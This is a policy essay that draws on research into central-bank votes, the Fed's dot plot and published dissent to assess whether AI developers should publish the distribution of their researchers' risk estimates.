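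An experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, also described by Apel and colleagues, suggests a problem that Flodén's defence doesn't address. Participants had to estimate something and received more information before giving their final estimate. Those who had to write down a first estimate gave substantially less accurate final estimates, because they neglected information that challenged their first one. Showing the first estimate to other people didn't make this worse. The participants seem to have wanted to be consistent for their own sake, so keeping their answers secret would not have helped.

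Apel and colleagues used the Riksbank's votes to try to tell stubbornness from careful thought. They reasoned that stubborn members would dissent more often and careful ones less. The average number of dissenting votes per meeting fell by about 0.5, which favours Flodén's explanation.

I would not put much weight on that result.

The estimated fall in the number of dissenters shrinks to a quarter of a person, and is no longer statistically significant, without one prolific member who argued at length against using interest rates to contain financial risks. Conformity would also reduce dissents, and Meade and Stasavage interpreted a similar fall at the Fed that way. Apel and colleagues think conformity is less likely at the Riksbank because nobody there expects unanimity, but we can't tell from the votes alone whether they are right.

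### A committee in the laboratory

In a real committee, nobody can be sure what each member privately knew. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, avoided this problem with an experiment on 132 students in Zurich. Committees of two had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, with each colour equally likely. On average, a quarter of members knew the colour for certain. The rest saw a clue that was right only 55% of the time. The two members exchanged messages and then voted. Blue was the default, so choosing red required both votes.

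An observer then estimated how likely each member was to be well informed. Members earned more money the higher this estimate was, and nothing directly for choosing the right colour. The researchers varied how much the observer could see, and the pairs made these errors:

| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
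| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, each vote and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Members under observation were reluctant to change their minds. Well-informed members had no reason to switch, so anyone who said blue and then voted red revealed that their clue had been poor. This reluctance did the most harm when one member knew the jar was red and the other had a misleading blue clue. These pairs never made a mistake when the observer saw only the decision, because the second member deferred to the first. They made mistakes 22.6% of the time when the observer also saw the votes, and 44.8% when the observer saw everything.

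Unlike in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, the audience made a large difference here, probably because changing one's mind revealed ignorance and cost money. Publishing only the votes led to almost as many errors as publishing everything, although Fehrler and Hughes had expected it to do no harm because members could still talk freely in private.

Publication did reduce errors when the jar was blue. Members who stuck to their own clues rarely all agreed on red, so they usually ended up with the default, blue, which was correct. A committee that needs everyone's agreement to act may therefore become more cautious when outsiders are watching, which helps only if caution is the right policy.

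The experiment probably overstates the harm. Real policymakers want to make good decisions as well as look clever, and they can respond to scrutiny by preparing better. The students had nothing to prepare, so this discipline effect could not appear.

### What carries over to a survey of researchers

These committees were all small, and their members could make decisions. A survey of several hundred researchers would be much larger and would give them no such power, and one researcher's answer would barely change the published result.

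The simplest version of the proposal, in which a developer publishes answers without names, is closer to how the two central banks worked before their reforms. The Riksbank already published its members' arguments anonymously, and the Fed's minutes summarized the discussion. Both reforms added names to a record that the public could partly see, so they are better evidence about the stronger versions of the proposal, in which researchers sign their estimates or reasons. None of these studies tested what happens when an organization that has kept its experts' views private starts to publish them anonymously.

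The FOMC results suggest that if a developer published names, junior researchers would change their behaviour most. They might support their estimates with more data but become less willing to question a senior colleague. The loss of debate, the best-supported finding at both banks, would matter less in a survey that people fill in alone than in a published, named record of the meeting where staff argued about the risk report.

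The consistency effect could appear even in an anonymous survey. If Falk and Zimmermann are right, a researcher who writes down 2% this year may give too little weight to next year's evidence, even if nobody else knows who wrote it. Committee members have to state a position at every meeting anyway, but many researchers might never have committed to a number if the survey hadn't asked.

Written reasons would also make anonymity harder to keep. Apel and colleagues wanted to identify the speakers in the Riksbank's old minutes, so they tested a program on later minutes, where they already knew who had spoken. Using only members' speeches and the minutes, it identified the speaker 60% to 65% of the time, and well over 80% of the time with additional information. They thought this was too inaccurate for their research, but it would alarm an employee who had criticized the company's risk report.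 Identifying one of several hundred researchers would be harder than identifying one of a dozen board members, but the members of a small safety team who often publish under their own names could be nearly as easy to identify.

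## What outsiders learn from a published spread of views

Even if publication makes committee members more guarded, a record of their disagreement may contain information that outsiders can't get from the decision alone. Economists can test this for committees that set interest rates by checking whether rates later move in the direction the minority wanted.

### How a split vote can hint at the next decision

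Interest rates usually change in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, while the opinions behind them can change by any amount. Suppose nine committee members must choose between 4.00% and 3.75%, and each votes for the option closer to the rate they think is right. Their estimates are 3.80, 3.83, 3.86, 3.89, 3.92, 3.94, 3.96, 3.98 and 4.00. Only three are below the midpoint of 3.875, so the rate stays at 4.00%. If bad economic news then lowers every estimate by 0.05, five of the nine fall below the midpoint and the committee cuts. Someone who knew only the first decision could not have guessed that such a small change of opinion would be enough to change it.

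Economists summarize a split vote on interest rates with the voting skew, which is the average rate that members voted for minus the rate adopted. Six votes for 4.00% and three for 3.75% average 3.917%, so the skew is −0.083 percentage points when 4.00% is adopted. A negative skew suggests a later cut, and a positive skew suggests a later rise.

The skew can mislead because it counts only votes about the rate. The FOMC's April 2026 vote had a slightly negative skew because Stephen Miran wanted a cut, but the committee's next move was to raise the rate in September. The three objections to the statement's wording, which the skew doesn't count, were a better clue to that move.

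In the October 2026 vote, two of twelve members wanted a quarter-point rise, which gives a skew of +0.042. Sahm (2026), in *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, expected a rise in December, but mainly because of officials' speeches and interviews.

### What votes predicted in five countries

Petra Gerlach-Kristen studied the Bank of England's votes from 1997 to 2002 in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (2004), and found that the skew helped to predict later rate changes. Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks’ Voting Records and Future Policy*, extended the test to the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden, and brought the British data up to February 2009. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each country:

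Δ*i*ₜ₊₁ = β₁ × *skew*ₜ + β₂ × Δ*i*ₜ + β₃ × *slope*ₜ + εₜ₊₁

- Δ*i*ₜ₊₁ is the change in the interest rate at the next meeting. The authors sorted changes into four or five categories, from a large cut to a large rise, and used an ordered probit, a statistical model for ranked categories.
- *skew*ₜ is the voting skew at the current meeting.
- Δ*i*ₜ is the latest rate change, which matters because central banks often follow one cut with another.
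- *slope*ₜ is the gap between 12-month and 3-month interest rates on loans between banks, on the day before the central bank released the votes. It stands for what financial markets already expected.
- εₜ₊₁ is the variation left over.

If investors already knew everything they could learn from the votes, β₁ would be close to zero once the equation included the slope. It was positive and statistically significant in all five countries, with or without the slope. Measuring market expectations over shorter periods or leaving out the financial crisis changed the results little.

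The paper also has a simpler count of how often dissenters were ahead of the committee. It covers meetings where the rate stayed the same and at least a quarter of members dissented, and counts how often the next meeting moved the rate the dissenters' way. The table shows those results beside two other figures, including the share of meetings with no rate change, which the same economists reported on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research.

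| Country | Votes that were split | Meetings with no rate change | Split votes followed by the change dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 46% | 66% | 71% |
| Hungary | 70% | 65% | 67% |
| Poland | 46% | 61% | 64% |
| Sweden | 19% | 62% | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 59% | 69% | 54% |

Horváth and colleagues' benchmark of 50% for the last column is too harsh on the British result, which barely exceeds it. The British rate rose or fell at only 31% of meetings, so always predicting a rise would have been right less than a third of the time. Some of the improvement probably comes from momentum, since dissents and rate changes both cluster when the economy is changing. The regression allows for this, but the simple count doesn't. Sweden's 80% rests on few cases because few of its votes were split.

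Poland and the Czech Republic are especially useful cases because they published their votes in unusual ways. Poland released its votes at least six weeks after each meeting, too late to help anyone predict the next decision. The votes still predicted that decision, and adding their skew raised a measure of the model's fit from 0.23 to 0.33. The delay therefore kept investors from using information that Polish board members already had.

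For several years, the Czech National Bank published its vote counts without saying who had voted which way. The counts alone helped predict interest rates. Horváth and colleagues conclude that a central bank worried about exposing its members should at least publish the count. Blinder and colleagues had argued the same. The Czech result is encouraging for a proposal to publish the spread of AI researchers' risk judgments without their names.

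The test has two weaknesses. The slope is a crude measure of what investors expected, but better ones, such as prices of interest-rate futures, did not exist in all five countries. Central banks usually released the votes together with the minutes, so some of the information found in the votes may have been available to anyone who read the minutes carefully.

### Members need different information

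A vote count helps outsiders only if members bring different information to the decision and vote on it independently. VoxEU's summary describes three ways a committee might reach its vote:

- In a democratic committee, everyone votes on their own reading of the economy, and the chair treats the other votes as evidence.
- In a consensual committee, the chair speaks first and the others tend to follow, so a unanimous vote may reflect little more than one person's information.
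- In an opportunistic committee, the chair finds out what the majority wants and proposes that, so the chair's own information is partly lost.

In simulations, votes predicted policy when members voted independently enough and each had imperfect evidence about the right interest rate. The democratic version of the simulation best fitted the votes from the five countries and the FOMC. The FOMC result is surprising because Greenspan steered the committee so firmly, and it suggests that even a guided committee's votes can contain some independent information.

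Committee members have good reasons to take one another's views into account. Firrell and Reinold (2021), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, model policymakers who weigh their own information and their colleagues' according to how reliable each seems. This should improve each member's vote, but the more weight members give to one another, the less outsiders learn from each extra vote.

This is a reason for developers to survey researchers before circulating the draft risk report. If 900 of 1,000 researchers choose "low" after reading a draft with that rating, their agreement may add little to it.

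### News that the ECB was divided

The ECB does not publish votes, but journalists often ask its president whether a decision was unanimous. Linta (2024), in *Forward Guidance and Credibility*, collected the answers from press conferences between November 2003 and November 2019. She counted "majority" and "consensus" as non-unanimous, because presidents used "consensus" when nobody blocked a decision but some members liked it more than others did.

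At the time, the ECB announced its decision 45 minutes before the press conference, so Linta could separate the effect of the decision from the effect of the president's remarks. From July 2013, the ECB was promising to keep interest rates low for a long time. When the president disclosed that a rate decision in this period had not been unanimous, market interest rates rose by 0.01 to 0.025 percentage points and share prices fell by about half a percent, compared with press conferences where the vote remained unknown. Investors behaved as if they were slightly less sure that rates would stay low. Linta found no such reaction between 2003 and 2011, and news of unanimity had no clear effect in either period.

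Linta concludes that disagreement made the ECB's promise less credible. That is plausible, but the result depends on only ten non-unanimous rate decisions, and the president was answering other questions at the same press conferences. Journalists may also have pressed hardest about the vote when they already suspected a dispute.

The lower credibility was not necessarily harmful, since investors should trust a promise less if many of the people behind it want to abandon it. But investors had no count of the dissenters and often no clear statement of what the dissenters wanted. Investors seem to have taken division as a sign of tighter policy, although the ECB only eased policy during this period. A published spread would at least have shown them which way the dissenters leaned. Anthropic left its readers in a similar position when it disclosed that its August rating was "genuinely contested".

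### How the Federal Reserve makes the dot plot

The Federal Reserve's dot plot, which shows officials' interest rate projections without their names, is closer than any vote to what a developer would publish. The Fed introduced it in 2012, when interest rates were near zero. According to *The Fed's Dot-Plot Predicament* (Timiraos, 2025), officials wanted to stimulate the economy by showing that they would keep rates low for longer than many investors expected.

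Four times a year, up to 19 Fed policymakers, including those without a vote, each project economic growth, unemployment, inflation and the interest rate. The rate projections cover the end of the current year and of the next two or three. Each policymaker gives the rate they think would be appropriate if the economy developed as they expect, which may differ from what they think the committee will do. The Fed plots each rate as a dot and reports the median.

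In June 2026, the dots revealed a division that the vote did not. The committee unanimously held its rate at 3.50 to 3.75%, as The Business Times' *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review* (2026) reported, so the voting skew was zero. But only 18 of the 19 policymakers had submitted a dot, and investingLive (2026) listed what they projected for the end of the year:

| Projected change by the end of 2026 | Policymakers |
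|---|---|
| A cut | 1 |
| No change | 8 |
| One quarter-point rise | 3 |
| Two quarter-point rises | 5 |
| Three quarter-point rises | 1 |

Half of them expected to need a higher rate, and the committee raised it in September. Investors had other reasons to expect the increase, so this one success doesn't show that they needed the dots. But the episode shows that people can agree on today's decision while disagreeing considerably about the next few months.

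The published median of 3.8% did not show that policymakers were evenly split. Of the 18 projections, the ninth-lowest was at the existing rate, whose midpoint is 3.625%, and the tenth was one step higher at 3.875%. The median is the average of those two, 3.75%, which no policymaker had projected and which rounds to 3.8%.

### How accurate the dots are, and how markets use them

The projections in the Fed's dot plot can be far off. In June 2024 the median projection was a single quarter-point cut by the end of the year, but the Fed cut rates by a full percentage point. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argued that the dot plot is probably more trouble than it's worth.

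Other forecasts miss too, though. *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) found that at many forecast horizons the dots had smaller errors than the average of private forecasters, statistical models and several measures based on market prices. This is partly because policymakers are forecasting their own decisions. A developer's researchers would have a similar advantage in forecasting when their company will finish a model, but not whether a model will cause a catastrophe.

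Investors respond cautiously to the dots. *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (D'Amico, King and Torralba, 2026) compares each median published from 2015 to 2026 with the median investors had predicted in a survey. When the published median was 0.25 percentage points higher than expected, market forecasts of the interest rate rose by only about 0.05 percentage points that day. The result was much the same in the half hour around publication, so the later press conference doesn't explain it.

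Market forecasts kept rising over roughly the next two quarters, to about 0.18 points above where they started. Actual interest rates also ended up about 0.18 points higher, so the original surprise was informative but too large. The long-run estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that investors were too slow to use the information.

The Fed updates the dots only once a quarter, and Engstrom found that forecasters, especially those who answer surveys, seem to give old dots too much weight when new economic data arrive. People may therefore discount a dot when it first comes out, then rely on it too much once it is out of date. AI changes faster than most economies, so a developer that surveyed its researchers once a year could leave outsiders relying on estimates made before its latest models existed.

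D'Amico and colleagues also found that investors' reaction to a surprising rate projection hardly changed after accounting for surprises in the growth and inflation projections. Investors therefore seem to learn mostly how policymakers would respond to given economic conditions. According to Money and Banking, conveying this is the main purpose of the Fed's communication.

When the dots were more spread out, investors reacted to the median about as strongly as usual. The paper suggests that disagreement may not reduce the information in the dot plot, though investors may be using more than the median. This is some reassurance for a developer worried that nobody will listen to divided researchers, but the people who read the dot plot are professionals with money at stake.

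### Why people mistake the dots for a promise

Fortune (2019) explained that a dot plot is neither a commitment nor an agreed forecast. Readers understandably mistake it for one, because the people making the projections will also set the interest rate, and the median looks like a plan they have agreed on. Each dot is also a single number that doesn't show how confident its author is. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, complained that "you can't communicate just how uncertain you really are", according to Timiraos.

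Focusing on the median also exaggerates small changes. In March 2025, four of the Fed's nineteen policymakers projected no interest rate cuts that year, four projected one, nine projected two and two projected three, so the median was two. If two of them had projected one cut instead of two, the median would have fallen to one and newspapers would have reported that the Fed had halved its planned cuts, although the average projected interest rate would have risen by less than 0.03 percentage points.

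Market prices suggest that investors understand the dots better than those headlines imply. If investors treated the median as a promise, a surprise of 0.25 points should have moved their forecasts by the full 0.25. D'Amico and colleagues found a reaction one-fifth that size.

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, is more worried about the policymakers. At his confirmation hearing in April 2026, he said that they "hold on to those forecasts longer than they should", as Fortune (2026) reported. D'Amico and colleagues found a little support for this consistency effect at longer horizons, where a change in the median tended to precede another in the same direction. If policymakers took in all the news at once, their revisions would not be so predictable. But the effect was not always statistically significant, and in 2024 Fed officials abandoned a published projection within three months.

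### Proposals to change the dot plot

Warsh was the policymaker who submitted no dot in June 2026. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that Warsh encouraged his colleagues to continue and said they had submitted theirs in pencil, with big erasers. His communications task force is reviewing the practice. Its leaders are Peter Fisher of the University of Washington, former Brazilian central bank president Arminio Fraga and former Bank of England governor Mervyn King (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) has continued to publish projections during the review, including a set in September.

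Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, warned in American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* that not telling the public how the Fed might react to new data would weaken accountability. Money and Banking recommends that the Fed disclose more by putting policymakers' names on their rate projections (the "dots") and showing each projection next to the same person's forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth. Readers could then tell whether two people wanted different rates because they expected different economies or because they would respond differently to the same one.

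Developers could publish each researcher's risk estimate together with that person's answers about timelines and safeguards, without naming anyone. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% might expect very capable AI within two years, or might expect it in twenty years and think the safeguards will fail. Linked answers would let readers distinguish these cases, although a full set of answers would be easier to trace to its author than a single number.

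Another option, which Timiraos described in 2025, would suit developers badly. The Fed could drop the dots and the median, and publish the full range along with the "central tendency", which leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections. This would reduce the fuss about small changes in the median. But with catastrophic risk, outsiders may care most about the highest estimates, and a range would not show whether one researcher or fifty had given a high estimate.

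### Which staff judgments events can check

Outsiders can partly check a committee member's vote to cut interest rates at the next meeting, usually within weeks, and a member's dot (their interest rate projection) at the end of the year it refers to. These checks show whether the committee later did what the member wanted or projected, but not whether that was the right policy.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can go unchecked for much longer. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 20%. A year without a catastrophe is about 1.24 times as likely under the lower estimate (0.99 / 0.80). An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would need about 14 such years to favour the lower one by 20 to 1. If the estimates were 0.1% and 1% a year, it would take about 330 years. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence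 than a year without one, but it would come too late to be of much use.

A developer could also ask questions that events will answer within a year:

| Question for researchers | What would settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Will one of our models score at least 85% on CoBench by 31 December? | The test result | The company runs the test and could change it |
| Will a model get out of its test environment in the next 12 months? | A disclosed incident or an outside evaluator's finding | An incident that nobody detects or discloses would count as a "no" |
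| Will the next risk report raise the misalignment rating above "low"? | The report | Management decides the answer |
| Will the company conclude this year that AI has doubled its rate of progress? | The company's formal finding | Management decides the answer |

Anthropic would expect a model able to replace its research staff to score roughly 85% on CoBench, the company's problem-diagnosis test. Outsiders would learn more about AI from questions about a test or an incident, especially if someone outside the company judged the result. The other two questions would mainly show whether researchers can predict what their managers will do.

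One way to score the answers is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a model reached 85% in time, a researcher who had given that an 80% chance would score 0.04, and one who had given it a 20% chance would score 0.64. Outsiders could calculate the staff's average score from a distribution without names, although they would need many questions to tell skill from luck.

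They should also compare it with the score of outside forecasters answering the same questions. Like the slope in Horváth and colleagues' equation, this would show whether the staff's answers added anything to what outsiders already expected. Researchers would probably do better on questions about unreleased models, which they can use and outsiders can't.

Scoring researchers on short-term questions could identify those who understand their models poorly. But the 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that good scores on these questions would not show who is right about catastrophe, the disagreement outsiders care about most.

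### What a shift could reveal before the rating changes

Official risk ratings also change in steps, so opinion inside a company can move a long way without affecting them. Suppose a developer asks its 1,000 researchers which rating they would give its current models, and repeats the question three months later:

| Rating | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 850 | 600 |
| Low | 140 | 350 |
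| Medium | 10 | 50 |

The official rating is "very low" throughout, and most researchers still agree with it in June. But if "very low" counts as 0, "low" as 1 and "medium" as 2, the researchers' average rating has risen from 0.16 to 0.45. This is equivalent to a growing voting skew, and outsiders could ask the company what happened in those three months.

A shift in researchers' views may predict a change in the official rating less reliably than a split vote at a central bank predicts a change in interest rates. Dissenting members of the bank's committee vote again at the next meeting and need to persuade only a few colleagues, while most researchers have no vote on the rating. Their views would predict a change only if managers listened to them or were responding to the same evidence. Nobody can test this yet, because no developer has published a series of staff ratings to compare with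 its official ones.

A change concentrated in a small group could be even more informative. If the 40 researchers who had tested a new model raised their estimate of a risk from 1% to 20%, while everyone else stayed at 1%, the company's mean would rise by only 0.76 points and its median would not move. The full distribution would show a new cluster at 20%. Readers of a single survey might wonder whether those 40 had misread the question, but a misreading is less likely if the same people had answered 1% to the same question three months earlier.

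The timing of the survey would determine whether outsiders could use the results. If Anthropic had surveyed its researchers in May 2026, midway between its two risk reports, and published the results promptly, outsiders could have seen whether opinion was moving away from "very low" three months before the company changed its rating.

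## When published disagreement makes a signal harder to read

A published spread can be informative and still leave its readers worse off. They might rely on it too heavily, or the disagreement might confuse them so that they understand the official position less well than before. Economists have studied the first danger mostly in theory, and have looked for the second among investors and households.

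### Relying too much on a public number

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to be right but also want to match one another. Investors are the obvious example, since a share is worth what someone else will pay for it. Each person's best choice is:

*a*ᵢ = (1 − *r*) × *E*ᵢ(θ) + *r* × *E*ᵢ(*ā*)

- *a*ᵢ is what person *i* does.
- θ is the truth that everyone is trying to estimate.
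- *ā* is the average of what everyone does.
- *E*ᵢ means person *i*'s best estimate.
- *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight people put on matching others.

Everyone sees a public signal, such as a published forecast, with precision α. Each person also has private information with precision β, and its errors are independent of everyone else's. (Precision is again the inverse of variance.)

Suppose a developer's staff survey gives 2030 as the year when AI will reach some level of ability, while an investor's own research gives 2040. If the two are equally reliable, the investor's best estimate is 2035. But other investors have seen the survey and not this research. The investor expects the others' private research to give 2035 on average, so expects their estimates to average 2032.5, halfway between that and the survey. The investor also expects them to expect one another's estimates to average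 2031.25, which is even closer to the survey. If *r* is 0.75, the investor ends up acting as if the answer were 2032, which gives the survey 80% of the weight when its reliability justifies only half.

This can do harm because of the way errors add up. As the economist Woodford explains, private errors tend to cancel across a large group, while an error in a public signal pushes everyone in the same direction. Morris and Shin judge welfare by how close people's actions come to the truth, because in their model one person's gain from matching the crowd is another's loss. They find that making the public signal slightly more precise lowers welfare when:

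α / β < (2*r* − 1) × (1 − *r*)

The right-hand side is positive only if *r* is above 0.5, so people have to care more about matching others than about being right. The table applies their formulas with *r* = 0.75 and β = 1.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| One eighth of private precision | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
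| Half | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Double | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

A public signal one eighth as precise as private information raises the average squared error by a third, even though everyone knows how imprecise the signal is and behaves rationally.

### Svensson's objection

The right-hand side of that condition is at most one eighth, when *r* is 0.75. In *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original paper, Svensson (2006) pointed out that improving a public signal can therefore do harm only if the signal is less than an eighth as precise as one person's private information. He thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any private investor.

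Svensson also compared publishing a signal with publishing nothing, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Publishing is better whenever α is above (2*r* − 1) × β. A public signal as precise as private information always meets this condition.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*. They added that the test becomes harder to pass when people care mainly about matching one another. If *r* is 0.95, for example, the public signal must be at least 90% as precise as private information.

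They also considered errors that the central bank and private investors share, such as a mistaken piece of conventional wisdom. In their example, the bank has two sources, one of which contains the shared error. Using both makes its estimate more accurate. But if the sources are equally reliable and *r* is 0.5, publishing that estimate leaves people with an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 if the bank ignores the source with the shared error. Svensson thought a shared error half as large was more sensible. Publishing the bank's best estimate then does better, with an error of 0.20.

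Other models give opposite results because their assumptions differ. Hellwig studied firms that set prices and found that public announcements always improve welfare, because they bring the firms' prices closer together. James and Lawler (2007) assumed that a central bank also uses its information to set policy, and found that disclosing the information is then always undesirable.

### Who might rely too much on a staff survey

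A staff survey would usually pass Svensson's test. Outsiders know very little about a developer's unreleased models, so even a rough survey of people who have used them would be more precise than most private information. Outside researchers may know as much as the staff about the long-run risk from AI. But even if shared errors made the average of 1,000 staff estimates only as informative as three independent ones, that average would be about three times as precise as one similar outsider's estimate.

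Shared errors are a bigger problem, because AI researchers inside and outside the company read many of the same papers. The basic model also assumes that the public signal is right on average. A company that tends to hire optimists would publish risk estimates that were too low year after year, and readers who didn't know this would gain much less from them.

Readers also differ in how much they want to match others. A voter deciding how much to worry about AI has little reason to copy other voters, while an investor has a strong reason to guess what other investors will do. Regulators in different countries may want to act together, but coordination could itself be useful to them, as it is for Hellwig's firms. James and Lawler's result seems less relevant because it depends on an institution using its information for the public's benefit even when it keeps that information private, and outsiders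 can't assume that a developer would do this.

Morris and Shin mention another problem that could matter more. When everyone relies on a public signal, private information loses some of its value, so people have less reason to pay for it. If a reassuring staff survey persuaded regulators to spend less on independent testing, the public would lose evidence that doesn't depend on what the company's employees think.

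The model deals with a single number, though, and people in it respond less to a signal they know is imprecise. An average published alone may look more reliable than it is. Publishing the spread with it would show readers that the researchers disagree, which might reduce the overreaction that Morris and Shin describe.

### Telling households about a split vote

Households are a better guide than investors to how the public might react to disagreement among AI researchers. For *Household Expectations and Dissent Among Policymakers*, Grebe and Tillmann (2022) ran an experiment in July 2021 on the Bundesbank's regular survey panel of German households, and 2,927 people completed it.

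Participants were to assume that the ECB aimed for 2% inflation, that inflation was 1% in 2021, and that the ECB had decided to keep its interest rate at 0%. They gave the lowest and highest inflation they expected over the next one to two years. The researchers then divided them at random into four groups. One group learned nothing more. The others read that the ECB's president had described the decision in one of three ways:

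- as unanimous
- as a majority decision, with dissenting votes
- as unanimous despite different opinions.

Finally, everyone spread 100 points over ten ranges of inflation to show how likely they thought each one was.

The 2022 paper concluded that dissent made households more uncertain about inflation, but the evidence for this is weak. The main analysis found no statistically significant difference between the effects of dissent and unanimity on the width of people's forecasts. The difference became significant when the researchers allowed the effect to vary with age or education. They registered the trial nearly two years after running it (AEA RCT Registry, *Household Expectations and Dissent Among Policymakers*, 2023), so the registration can't show whether they planned that analysis in advance.

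The published version, *Household expectations and dissent among policymakers* (Grebe and Tillmann, 2025), is more cautious, reporting that the difference between dissent and unanimity was not significant. News of either kind of vote increased uncertainty among people who had been relatively certain before and reduced it among the other 60%.

The 2022 estimates suggest that the dividing line was a gap of about two percentage points between a person's lowest and highest forecasts. News of dissent widened ranges smaller than this and narrowed larger ones. Confident people had reason to become less sure when they learned that the ECB's own council disagreed. Why unsure people became surer is less obvious, although any detail about how the council had decided may have helped them.

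Reading about dissent also changed how much inflation people expected. The estimates imply that someone who had initially expected 2% lowered their forecast by 0.10 to 0.15 points, compared with someone who had read nothing about the vote. Grebe and Tillmann suggest that people assumed the dissenters wanted to raise the interest rate because it was already at zero, though the message hadn't said so.

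In 2022, Grebe and Tillmann concluded that it is harmful to report dissent "without additional information about the nature of dissent". Their summary for policymakers, *Dissent in the ECB's Governing Council increases households' inflation uncertainty*, advises that the council "should speak with one voice". The earlier conclusion fits their results better, because most households became less uncertain after hearing about the vote, whether or not it was unanimous. A council that hid a real split would also give households a false impression.

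Of the three messages in the experiment, the one about a unanimous decision "despite different opinions" is closest to what Anthropic published in August, when it disclosed an internal argument and then gave a single rating. It was also the least informative. People who read it relied more on their first forecasts than did people told nothing about the vote, and those who started out unsure ended up slightly more uncertain.

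### Committee members who speak separately

Central bankers also disagree in public between meetings. Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2013), in *Dispersed communication by central bank committees and the predictability of monetary policy decisions*, collected 172 statements that FOMC members made in speeches and interviews from 1994 to 2004. They labelled each as leaning towards higher rates, lower rates or neither, and checked how well market participants in a Reuters poll predicted the next decision.

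The predictions were worse when members contradicted one another. Moving from complete agreement to complete disagreement raised the error by about 0.05 percentage points, which is large compared with the average error of 0.034 points. Disagreement was usually much milder, but Ehrmann and Fratzscher calculate that it still accounted for a third to a half of the errors. They had reported a similar pattern in *How should central banks communicate?*, which also covered the Bank of England and the ECB.

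For a given amount of disagreement, each additional statement reduced the error by up to about 0.01 points, so the number of statements was not itself the problem.

Ehrmann and Fratzscher allowed for uncertainty about the economy, but they couldn't observe how close the committee was to an even split. If ten members lean one way and nine the other, the decision will be hard to predict whether or not they disagree in public. If the members had stayed silent, investors might have been just as wrong but more confident. The study also covers only 80 meetings.

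Investors also heard only a small sample of opinion, averaging just over two statements between meetings from a committee with 19 participants. A voting record covers every voter on the same question and date, which may be why split votes helped outsiders predict later decisions while conflicting speeches made prediction harder. But formal votes may not always help. *Dissent in Monetary Policy Decisions* (Blot, Hubert and Labondance, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Ainsley which found that publishing votes made inflation expectations less accurate.

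Stray remarks have been common at the ECB. Akkaya, Bitter and colleagues (2025), in *From press conferences to speeches*, found that what council members say between meetings has a substantial effect on asset prices over time. In an OMFIF article, Kraemer complained of a threatened "cacophony" on the 25-member council, after an average of one member a day had spoken to the media in February 2022. During the 2019 dispute, some members had leaked that two of the bank's internal committees had allegedly advised against its decision. Kraemer blamed secrecy for much of this, because members who can't put a disagreement on record have more reason to take it to the press.

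The public hears from AI developers' staff through letters, interviews and anonymous briefings, which resemble those speeches and leaks more than a vote. They come from a few people at a time, on different dates and about different questions. The evidence that many voices confuse outsiders therefore counts against the present arrangement at least as much as against publishing the complete spread. If a developer published the spread, readers could check how many of its researchers shared a view expressed in an interview.

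### Noise and honest uncertainty

A reader who becomes less certain is not necessarily worse informed. Disagreement adds noise if it makes people's forecasts less accurate, but widening forecasts that were too narrow is an improvement. Grebe and Tillmann measured how wide the forecasts were, which isn't enough to tell whether disagreement made them better or worse.

German inflation went above 8% in 2022. A household that had felt sure in July 2021 that inflation would stay between 1% and 2% would have done better with a wider forecast. That would have been partly luck, since few people expected such a large rise, but it shows why economists shouldn't treat every increase in uncertainty as harmful.

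Blot and colleagues looked for confusion among investors and didn't find it. They identified 60 ECB press conferences between 1999 and 2023 at which the president disclosed dissent. For those held since 2012, they used recordings to find the moment of disclosure and see how prices moved around it. Share prices fell, but a standard measure of how much investors expect them to fluctuate did not rise. Expected interest rates over the next year didn't change either, so investors don't seem to have taken dissent as the general sign of tighter policy that Linta's smaller set of cases had suggested it was. Share prices fell only when the ECB had left its policy unchanged. Blot and colleagues think investors were disappointed because they took dissent as a sign that a minority was blocking action. If so, investors drew a specific conclusion about the council and did not become less certain in general.

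Knowing how uncertain an AI risk estimate is helps most when someone can still gather evidence. Suppose all the researchers at one company put the risk from a new model at 2%, while at another half say 0.1% and half say 3.9%. The average is 2% at both. A regulator who had to make a permanent decision that day might treat the two companies alike. A regulator who could first order three months of outside testing should be more interested in the second company, because the tests might show which half of its researchers was right. This would not apply if the two halves had been judging different models.

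### Quoting only the highest answer

A journalist with a thousand estimates of catastrophic risk will be tempted to lead with the largest. The headline might be accurate, but readers would learn little about the company from it, because large surveys nearly always contain some extreme answers. Suppose one researcher in 200 at any company would answer 90% or more, whether from conviction, carelessness or a misreading of the question. The chance of at least one such answer is 8% in a survey of 16 people, 39% in a survey of 100 and over 99% in a survey of 1,000. If three companies ran these surveys, the largest would almost certainly get the alarming headline, even if opinion was the same at all three.

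Developers could be selective in the other direction. A press office could truthfully announce that some of the company's safety researchers see no meaningful risk.

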